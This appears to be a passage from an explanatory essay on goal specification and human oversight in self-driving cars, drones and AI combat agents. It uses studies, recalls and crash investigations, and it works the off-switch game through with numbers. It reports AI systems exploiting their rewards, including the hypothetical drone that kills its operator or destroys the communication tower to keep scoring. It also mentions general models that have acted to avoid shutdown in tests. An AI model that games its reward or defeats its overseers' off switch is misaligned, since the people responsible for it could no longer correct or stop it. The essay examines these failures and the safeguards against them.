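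Backing up at a junction is considerate, but merging in front of another driver works because that driver doesn't want a crash. The car can increase its reward by making things worse for the other driver, and a more accurate model of people would make it better at this. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that cars that plan this way "are starting to become more aggressive". It proposes a courtesy term, which makes the car account for the inconvenience it causes other drivers, and reports that the term also helps explain how people drive.

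Self-driving cars have almost no information about the engineers who oversee them, but these experiments show that a narrow system can plan its actions to influence people. The influence lasts a few seconds and works only through the car's movement, which makes it easy to observe. A general AI could influence people through conversation over weeks, and they might not notice.

### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

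A car's own passenger is an obvious choice of person for it to learn its goal from. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether passengers want a car that copies their own driving. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, they rode in four simulated cars. One replayed their own driving, one copied another participant, one drove aggressively and one drove defensively. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that nobody would recognise their own drive.

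Nine of the 15 participants preferred a driving style other than their own in at least one of four tasks, and on average people chose a more defensive style than the one they used. In each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The style people preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their real one. One participant, shown their own driving, complained that the car left more room than they would have.

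The study was small, with mostly young students in a simulator that didn't move, and preferences varied from task to task. It still identifies a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which would have inferred the wrong goal from perfectly accurate recordings. Asking people to compare rides avoids this mistake. The problem also affects newer work on personalised cars, such as Drive My Way, which adapts a driving model to a person's habits and to spoken or written requests. A request such as "drive more gently" may be a better guide than the person's habits.

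### Passengers and pedestrians

A self-driving car's choices affect the safety of pedestrians as well as its passenger. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans in six online surveys what a car should do if it could save pedestrians only by killing its passenger. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, an average of 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save just one pedestrian.

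People were less keen to ride in such a car. On a scale up to 100, the median likelihood of buying was 50 for a car that always put its passengers' safety first, and 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a family member to save more people. Regulation didn't solve the problem, as the median likelihood of buying was 59 without a law requiring cars to minimise deaths and 21 with one.

Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that such a law could lead to more deaths by delaying safer cars. For example, if self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and the law would prevent five more, a two-day delay would cancel out a year of the law's benefit. The researchers acknowledge that what people said about a product they couldn't yet buy is weak evidence of what they would do. But the surveys do show that the same person can give different answers as a citizen and as a customer, so what developers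 learn about people's wishes depends on the role in which they ask them.

The Moral Machine, a website that presented similar dilemmas, collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors chose which of two groups a car should spare, and the groups could include pets as well as people. They strongly favoured saving more lives and saving the young. Their answers varied across three large clusters of countries, so a worldwide average would hide disagreement.

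Critics doubt that these answers should guide anyone. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that people appeared to want lives treated unequally only because the website forced them to choose one group over another. When they added the option of treating lives equally, most people chose it. The objection is strong, and it applies to preference learning in general, since a model can only learn from the options that people see.

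*Machine Ethics* objects to the whole approach, on the grounds that ethics involves thinking critically about what the majority does. It also cites the argument that engineers should work on avoiding deaths rather than choosing whom to kill. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* points out that the Moral Machine assumed a car recognises everyone with complete certainty and knows who will die. A real car might be 80% sure that an object is a person and have no reliable estimate of who would survive.

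Ordinary driving still divides risk between people. A car that gives a cyclist an extra half metre moves closer to oncoming traffic, and one that brakes early for a possible pedestrian is more likely to be hit from behind. Developers make these choices whenever they set a safety margin, so surveys about them would be more useful than surveys about whom a car should sacrifice. *Goodness behind a wheel* is closer to what developers need because it studies moral judgements in realistic traffic simulations. It describes a proposal to combine ordinary people's intuitions with experts' judgement.

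### The rolling stop

Tesla's rolling-stop recall shows what can happen when a common habit conflicts with the law. Many drivers slow down at a stop sign, see that nobody is coming and carry on without quite stopping. In October 2020, Tesla gave the test version of its Full Self-Driving software a feature that did the same. Tesla's account of it is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The car could go through a junction where every road had a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph, if:

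- the driver had turned the feature on
- the car was already travelling below 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby
- visibility was good enough
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less

If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely. Tesla told drivers in the description of the software's "Assertive" setting that the car might perform rolling stops, according to Fox Business' *Tesla recalling 54,000 Full Self-Driving vehicles that may run stop signs*.

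NHTSA officials met Tesla twice in January 2022, and the day after the second meeting Tesla agreed to disable the feature in all 53,822 affected vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. He may have been right about the cases that met every condition, but the conditions depended on the car detecting everyone nearby. A full stop gives the car more time to detect a cyclist it has missed. Pedestrians also have reason to expect a car to stop at a stop sign.

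Drivers had chosen the rolling-stop feature, and it resembled what many people do, but the law also reflects the interests of people who never bought a Tesla. Learning the preferences of Tesla's customers more accurately wouldn't have removed the conflict with the law, and might have made rolling stops more frequent.

Tesla's engineers had written this behaviour down, so regulators could read the conditions for it and Tesla could switch it off. A network that copies human drivers can pick up the same habit without anyone deciding that it should. Tesla had further trouble with traffic rules while parts of the software were still hand-written. In February 2023 it recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the test software, for faults that included incomplete stops and not always following speed limits, according to Fortune (2023). Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding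 in School Zones* (2026) reports that in October 2026 US regulators were looking into a claim that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit near schools. The claim is so far unproven, and speeding could have causes other than imitation.

Developers can also bring human habits back in when they repair a model. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) describes training a driving model on the moments when people take over from it, and acknowledges in its full title that this data is imperfect. A driver who takes over to avoid a crash provides a valuable example, but the data has the same format when a driver gets impatient at an empty junction and presses the accelerator. To filter out the impatient takeovers, developers need a written rule about stop signs, even if the car learns the rest of its driving from people.

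## Drone missions and the human who can stop them

A driver who dislikes what an automated car is doing can usually press the brake. A drone has nobody on board, so its operator can stop it only by radio, sometimes from many kilometres away, and it can't pull over while it waits for instructions. Its designers have to make sure that it obeys the commands it receives, and decide in advance what it should do if the radio link fails.

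### When the radio link fails

Hills, buildings, interference and distance can cut a drone's radio link. When a vehicle can't continue, it should reach a safe state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. A car can often do this by stopping at the kerb. A drone can stay in the air only while its battery lasts, and each of the usual default responses to a lost link is wrong in some circumstances.

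| Default | Why designers choose it | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hover and wait | Many links come back within seconds | Waiting uses up the battery that the drone needs for anything else |
| Return to the launch point | The operator is there and the ground is clear | A crane may stand on the direct route, or the operator may have launched from a boat that has since moved |
| Land at once | The drone spends the least time out of contact | It may be above a motorway, a lake or a playground |
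| Continue the mission | Someone has already checked the route | The operator may have been trying to stop the flight because an air ambulance was approaching |

Suppose the delivery drone cruises at 15 m/s and loses its link 4 km from the warehouse, with six minutes of battery left. In still air it would get home in about four and a half minutes. Against an 8 m/s headwind it would travel at only 7 m/s and need nine and a half minutes, so it would come down about 1.5 km short of the warehouse.

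Designers can combine the defaults. The drone might hover for 20 seconds, then return if it has enough battery for the measured wind, and otherwise land in the nearest field checked beforehand. This is better than any single default, but designers must still guess, before they know the circumstances, what the operator would want.

A good default helps only if it runs. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link to its operators during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault stopped it from returning to base automatically, as it should have, and it flew about 23 miles, into restricted airspace near Washington, The New York Times reported that month.

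In war, the enemy may cut the link between a drone and its operator. If a military drone always goes home when it loses contact, anyone with a strong enough jammer can defeat it. Armed forces therefore have a reason to program drones to continue their missions, which for an armed drone can mean attacking when nobody can call it off.

### A racing drone's reward

Most civil drones follow a planned route with conventional control software. Developers turn to training when the flying itself is difficult, as in drone racing. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe Swift, a drone that raced three human champions around a course of seven gates. They trained it in simulation with the reward

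reward = progress + camera + smoothness − crash

The progress term is proportional to how much closer the drone has come to the next gate since the previous step. The drone loses the same amount for moving away, so it can't collect points by circling, as the simulated bicycle did. The camera term is highest when the camera points at the centre of the next gate, which helps the drone estimate its position. The smoothness term discourages abrupt commands. If the drone hits a gate or leaves the course, it loses 5 points and the practice flight ends.

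Training Swift took 50 minutes on one workstation. The researchers then used about 50 seconds of real flight to measure how the simulator differed from reality, corrected the simulator, and trained Swift a little more. Swift won 15 of its 25 races and set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human.

The goal in a race is to finish first, but Swift's reward has no term for an opponent, and Swift has no information about one. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Swift always flies for the fastest expected time. Kaufmann and colleagues note that it may therefore risk too much when it is ahead and too little when it is behind. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the other drone, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower.

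The camera term is a form of shaping, since looking at a gate doesn't in itself win a race, but it seems to have done little harm. Swift turned to face the next gate later than the human pilots did, perhaps because it had learned to rely on other cues. The small crash penalty is also easier to justify for a racing drone than for a car. A drone that collects more than 5 points before crashing scores higher than one that never takes off. Most racing pilots would agree with that ranking, because a crash usually breaks only the drone.

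### A dogfight agent and the 500-foot rule

In August 2020, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest in which AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. The winning agent, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the contest.

Heron's agent turned straight towards its opponent, fired, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity reported that human pilots in training normally may not face off directly or come within 500 feet of each other. The distance prevents accidents, and in combat, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

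Whether this was specification gaming depends on what the contest was for. If the aim was to win a simulated gunfight, the agent had found a strong tactic that people avoid because they could die. But the score left out a great deal if the aim was to learn how to fly real F-16s. Defense News (2024) reports that DARPA's simulated agents had not yet learned the combat training rules or even the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

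The agent also had exact information about both aircraft, which never happens in real combat (Aviation Today, 2020). Two jets closing at a combined 400 m/s cover 100 feet in less than a tenth of a second, so a small error in the opponent's estimated position could turn a narrow miss into a collision.

DARPA and the US Air Force changed how they trained AI dogfighting agents before testing them in flight on the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test flight software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the developers added rules against overloading the airframe. They also trained and tested the agents on avoiding collisions, following combat training rules and firing only when the line of fire was clear, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

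According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team flew 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the X-62A flew what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first dogfights in the air between an AI and a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. According to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, DARPA said the AI broke no training rules during the campaign. The Air Force kept the dogfight results secret.

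This is reasonable evidence that a narrow system can learn a rule once somebody puts it into training, but 21 flights of a closely supervised test aircraft can't show how often an agent would break the rule in a large fleet. The fix also depended on people noticing what was missing, which was easy in this case because pilots already had a written rule about 500 feet.

Safety pilots sat in the X-62A with a switch that could disconnect the AI, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* says they never had to use it in the dogfights. They would have had little time to do so, because the closest passes took place at 1,200 mph, and at that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. DefenseScoop quotes Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, as saying of combat, "If a human being is in the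 loop, you will lose." He thought people could supervise the AI but not intervene in time.

If people are too slow, another program can watch the limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes one that its developers flew on the X-62A in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) uses control barrier functions, which work as follows in their simplest form. An engineer chooses a quantity h that is positive while the aircraft is safe, such as its height above a minimum altitude, and the program enforces

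rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

With α = 0.1 per second, a jet 500 metres above the minimum altitude may descend at up to 50 m/s, and one 50 metres above it at up to 5 m/s, so the jet can approach the minimum but never cross it. The program on the X-62A blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the jet within its limits. Human pilots flew the tests and deliberately pushed against the limits, and the program passed all 14 test points.

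Later flights were closer to real conditions. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that AI agents flew 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor instead of the perfect information that Heron's agent had. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown a converted standard F-16 with a human "on the loop", meaning a person watches and can step in but doesn't approve each action.

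### What "destroy the target" leaves out

A dogfight agent can assume that the aircraft in front of it is the enemy, but an armed drone over a town may not be able to assume the same of its target. The goal "destroy the target" also leaves out three requirements of the laws of war: attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and call off an attack if it turns out to break either rule.

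Identifying targets is difficult partly because targets are rare. Suppose one in every 100 vehicles on a road is a missile launcher, and a drone's software recognises 95% of launchers but also mistakes 2% of other vehicles for launchers. Among 10,000 vehicles, it will correctly flag 95 launchers and wrongly flag 198 lorries and buses. About two thirds of the vehicles it would attack are harmless, even though it classifies about 98% of all vehicles correctly.

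Proportion is harder, because the drone would need to compare two things that have no common unit. Commanders have to judge whether the expected military gain justifies the expected civilian harm, and they disagree about it. An engineer could write

score = value of target − w × expected civilian deaths

but choosing w would mean deciding how many civilians a missile launcher is worth. The value of the target also changes with the battle. A launcher that is about to fire on a city matters more than one with no missiles, and the drone may not be able to tell them apart.

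The third missing part is permission to stop. If training rewards only destroyed targets, a drone that turns back because a school bus has pulled up beside the launcher scores the same as one that gets lost. Designers have to score a justified abort at least as high as a mission that never started, and much higher than a wrongful strike. They also have to keep the abort possible until the last moment, which is difficult when the enemy is jamming the link.

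DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which began in 2024, aims to measure how hard such decisions are. It doesn't build weapons. Its contractors create simulated military scenarios, vary them to make the ethical choice harder, and develop benchmarks for whether an autonomous system is ready to handle them. For example, the launcher might first stand alone in a desert, then beside an empty clinic, then beside a clinic that may have patients inside. Such a benchmark could show where a system's judgement starts to fail, though people would first have to agree on the right answers.

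### Measuring agreement with a human decision-maker

Another DARPA programme, In the Moment, deals with decisions on which experts disagree. It started with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first, rather than targeting. Under the method DARPA (2022) announced, researchers give difficult scenarios to people trusted to make such decisions and record the distribution of their answers. They then give an algorithm the same scenarios and see where its answers fall in that distribution.

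The result is an alignment score between one person and one algorithm. Turek (2024) says in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* that the programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. Most tests of autonomous systems count errors, but an error rate means little when there is no agreed right answer.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version built for triage. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios that test six attributes: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, staying with current patients, moral desert and saving the most people. Each scenario offers choices that fit a high or low level of an attribute. Alignment accuracy is how often the model picks the choice that matches the level the researchers asked for.

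To steer a model towards fairness, Hu and colleagues described fairness to it and sampled ten answers to each scenario, five with instructions to be very fair and five with instructions not to be. Each "fair" answer added one vote to the choice it picked, and each "unfair" answer subtracted one. Suppose four of the "fair" answers and one of the "unfair" ones pick patient A, while the rest pick patient B. Patient A gets 4 − 1 = 3 votes and patient B gets 1 − 4 = −3, so the model chooses A. With this method, a version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, matched high targets 83% of the time and low targets 86%. Without it, the model matched each about 50% of the time.

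In *ALIGN* (2025), a model is "aligned" to the extent that its choices match a particular decision-maker's values. In one example, a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, the thief more seriously. The ordinary model treats the thief first. When set to value moral desert highly, it treats the other person first because that person has more "moral merit". A system can get a perfect alignment score for matching such a decision-maker and still break the law, because the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which wounded soldiers are treated.

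The same difficulty would arise if anyone used such a score for armed drones. Agreement with a commander is worth having unless the commander is reckless, in which case it is dangerous. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) finds that people are more willing to trust and delegate to AI systems whose decision-making attributes match their own. This is good news for the programme, but people may also delegate readily to a system that shares their mistakes.

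The programme is moving towards less supervision. DARPA (2023) planned a second phase on triage after mass-casualty events, which began in April 2025. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by Kitware, one of the contractors, says this phase extends the work to cybersecurity and to decisions with the human "off the loop". The target is for people to prefer delegating to the aligned system 85% of the time, up from 60%.

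### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about a drone that resists its operator is a thought experiment. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. Reports such as DroneXL (2023) presented it as a simulation the US military had run.

In the story, as PolitiFact recounts it, a drone has to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gives the final go-ahead. The drone gets points for destroying sites. When the operator says no, the drone loses the chance to score, so it kills the operator. The designers then train it not to kill the operator, and it destroys the communication tower the operator uses.

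On 2 June 2023 the society added a correction to its website. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He still thought the outcome plausible. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* quotes a fuller statement, in which he said, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to." The story is therefore not evidence that any drone has done this, but it describes a real fault in a reward function.

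Suppose each site is worth 10 points and the operator forbids three attacks out of ten. A drone that obeys scores 70 points, while one that kills the operator first scores 100. A penalty of more than 30 points for killing the operator would make obeying the better option, but the drone could still destroy the communications tower without penalty. The designers could add penalties for destroying the tower, then the antenna, then the power supply, but there would always be another object they had not covered.

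A better repair is to give the drone points only for attacks that the operator has approved, so that destroying the tower stops it from scoring at all. But if silence counts as approval, the drone still gains by cutting the link. This is the lost-link problem again, and it suggests that an armed drone should treat silence as a refusal. Even then, the drone could score more by making a doubtful target look certain to the operator.

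The story also requires a simulation that includes the operator and the tower as objects the drone can shoot, and in which shooting them stops the refusals. The drone could then learn to shoot them by trial and error, without any understanding of people, just as the boat found its circle of targets. A drone could not use this strategy if its weapon fired only when a separate system released it.

### The off-switch game

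Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. It can act without asking, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

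Suppose a drone's software is considering an emergency landing in a field. The landing is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, because there may be people in the long grass. The operator has a better view and always judges correctly. The average values are

act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switch off: 0

ask: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is best because the operator allows the good landings and stops the bad ones. For the general case, let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The advantage of asking over the best alternative is

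Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be good and could be bad, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good.

People make mistakes, though. Suppose the software is 95% sure that the field is clear, and a tired operator gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. Then

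act at once: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5

ask: 0.95 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.3 × (−20) = 6.35

The machine now does better by not asking. At this level of confidence, asking is better only if the operator is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time. At the earlier level of 60%, asking even the tired operator would be worth 1.8, still more than acting or switching off. The machine's confidence therefore matters as much as the quality of the human's judgement.

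Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the value of the action, and P(correction) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the human's decisions track what is good. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch were triggered at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

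An operator's order to land is evidence that something is wrong with the flight, so the drone should abandon its mission at once. If the drone loses its link by accident, such as when a hill blocks the signal, it learns no more about the operator's wishes than it would from a lightning strike. It can then reasonably choose whichever default is safest.

An aligned system may still refuse to hand over control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it shouldn't give the child an off switch. F-16s already have a system that takes control if the pilot is about to hit the ground or another aircraft and isn't reacting. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it has saved a number of lives. An unconscious pilot can't judge what to do, and the system can be almost certain that hitting the ground is bad.

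A system with the wrong goal can be just as certain, which makes it dangerous. If the delivery drone's software assigned no harm to flying over a playground, the drone would fly over one without asking its operator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that too much confidence makes a machine hard to correct, while too little makes it useless. A delivery drone that asked about every landing would need an operator for each parcel. They also found that extra uncertainty reduces a machine's usefulness more when it has more actions available, which is a problem for general agents because they can act in so many ways.

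The game is also limited to a single decision, and the human's answer is the robot's only source of information. If there were another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. The largest assumption is that the robot's goal is the human's good. Training a drone on points for deliveries doesn't give it that goal. The paper describes two alternatives that assume less about the robot's goal. Nate Soares and colleagues tried to make a machine indifferent to being switched off, and Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied training methods in which interruptions don't distort what the machine learns.

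Drone makers mostly avoid the off-switch game by putting the order to land in a separate program that the planner can't alter, so it can't act without permission. This is a better safeguard than giving the planner well-calibrated uncertainty about what the human wants, as long as the software can't access the switch.

### Has a drone resisted its operator?

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which a fielded narrow drone acted to keep its operator from stopping it. Drones do sometimes fail to follow commands, as the Fire Scout did in 2010, but that drone had a broken return routine and wasn't trying to stay in the air. Staying in operation is one of the instrumental goals that Bostrom described, and a planner that only compares flight paths can't pursue it. A drone could pursue it if its maker put a general language model in charge of the flight, since general models have acted to avoid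 being shut down or replaced in some tests.

The record has gaps because armed forces keep many of their failures secret. Automation can also work against its operators without any goal of survival. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after software that relied on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' commands. The software had too much authority, and the pilots didn't overrule it in time. For narrow systems, this is a more realistic danger than a drone that defends its off switch. Ordinary engineering can reduce it, for example by adding a second sensor and limiting how often the software can intervene.

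### The rules at the end of 2026

US policy on armed drones rests on Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before they are fielded, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

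The directive also states some of what "destroy the target" leaves out. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are sensible, but the word "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways, and the directive doesn't say how quickly an operator must be able to intervene.

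The US is building up its autonomous forces. Four of the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside fighters, are undergoing their largest tests so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. An internal memo dated 30 November sets a target for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, DefenseScoop reported in December 2026.

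No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments didn't decide whether it will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the experts take the full two years, the planned US command could already have been operating for about a year when they finish.

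## What failures on public roads show about goals and repairs

Armed forces can keep a drone's failures secret, but a company whose driverless car injures someone on an American street has to report the crash to NHTSA. If the company recalls its software, it also has to describe the defect in a public report. We can use these records to test two claims. The first is that self-driving cars fail because people gave them the wrong goal, which would make road safety largely a matter of alignment. The second, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that companies find and repair failures while the stakes are still low.

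Failures on real roads often combine a badly stated goal, like the delivery drone's at the playground, with wrong information, like what it had at the telephone wire.

### Uber in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a marked crossing.

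Most of this was a failure of information, but Uber had also made two decisions about emergencies. Its cars had been reacting to false alarms, so engineers made the software wait one second before braking hard. They also programmed it to sound a warning and slow down gradually if even hard braking couldn't prevent the collision. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited for one second. A rule based on the energy of a collision, like the one Censi and colleagues proposed, would have favoured braking hard even when it was too late to stop.

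Uber was relying on the operator to step in, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Uber later removed the one-second delay and ran the recorded sensor data through its revised software, which detected Herzberg 88 metres away and began braking four seconds before the impact. This is good evidence that the new software would have prevented this crash, but much weaker evidence about other crashes, because the engineers knew which one they were trying to prevent.

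### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then drove towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. After a minor side impact, the car was supposed to pull over to avoid blocking traffic. Pulling over is usually a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, and San Francisco officials had complained about Cruise cars stopping in the road. The car had wrong information, but its rule also lacked an exception. If the rule had required the car to stay where it was after hitting a person until someone had looked underneath, the car might not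 have dragged her, even if it had still misjudged the impact.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed how they respond to a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had covered only about 5 million miles without a driver, so the company was unlikely to discover the fault on the road before it hurt someone.

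Regulators also struggled to find out what had happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging.

### How the school-bus fault arose

In most of the US, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to children who were getting off. A local television station broadcast a video. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October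 because of media coverage. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and this feature had been in the software for some time without causing the problem. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

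Waymo's software ranked two sensible aims in the wrong order. It gave clearing the way priority over staying stopped for a school bus, but a driver has to stay stopped even if the car really is in the way. The fault appeared only when Waymo changed the prediction module, because the older predictions had rarely brought the two aims into conflict. Waymo's repair reversed the order.

This is a clear example of a badly stated goal in a commercial self-driving car, and it shows that such a fault can remain after extensive testing. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, about two months before the new release reached most of its cars.

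Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in the number of its cars passing school buses. On 30 October the company decided not to wait for its next regular release, and between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected cars. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. The first known incident was on 22 September, eight weeks before the company finished the updates. A conventional recall, in which owners have to take their cars to a garage, would almost certainly have taken longer.

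### What happened after the repair

The violations continued. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. Topka (2025) notes in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* that the district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of the incidents came after Waymo's 5 November letter reassuring the district about software updates.

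Some of those five could have involved cars still waiting for the update, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials had identified at least three incidents after that date. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Education Week (2026) reported that by late January the district had counted 23 incidents and the NTSB had begun its own investigation.

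NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

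In this incident, the car stopped and requested help, as most people would want an uncertain machine to do, but the human gave it the wrong answer. In the off-switch game, asking a human stops being worthwhile if the human makes too many mistakes. Here, a single mistake was enough to cause a failure. Waymo's repair had ordered the car's goals correctly, but that couldn't help once the software was treating the signals as off.

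In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that it covers 2,895 cars. According to NHTSA's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents identified in the agency's earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. The agency kept the total confidential. Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March.

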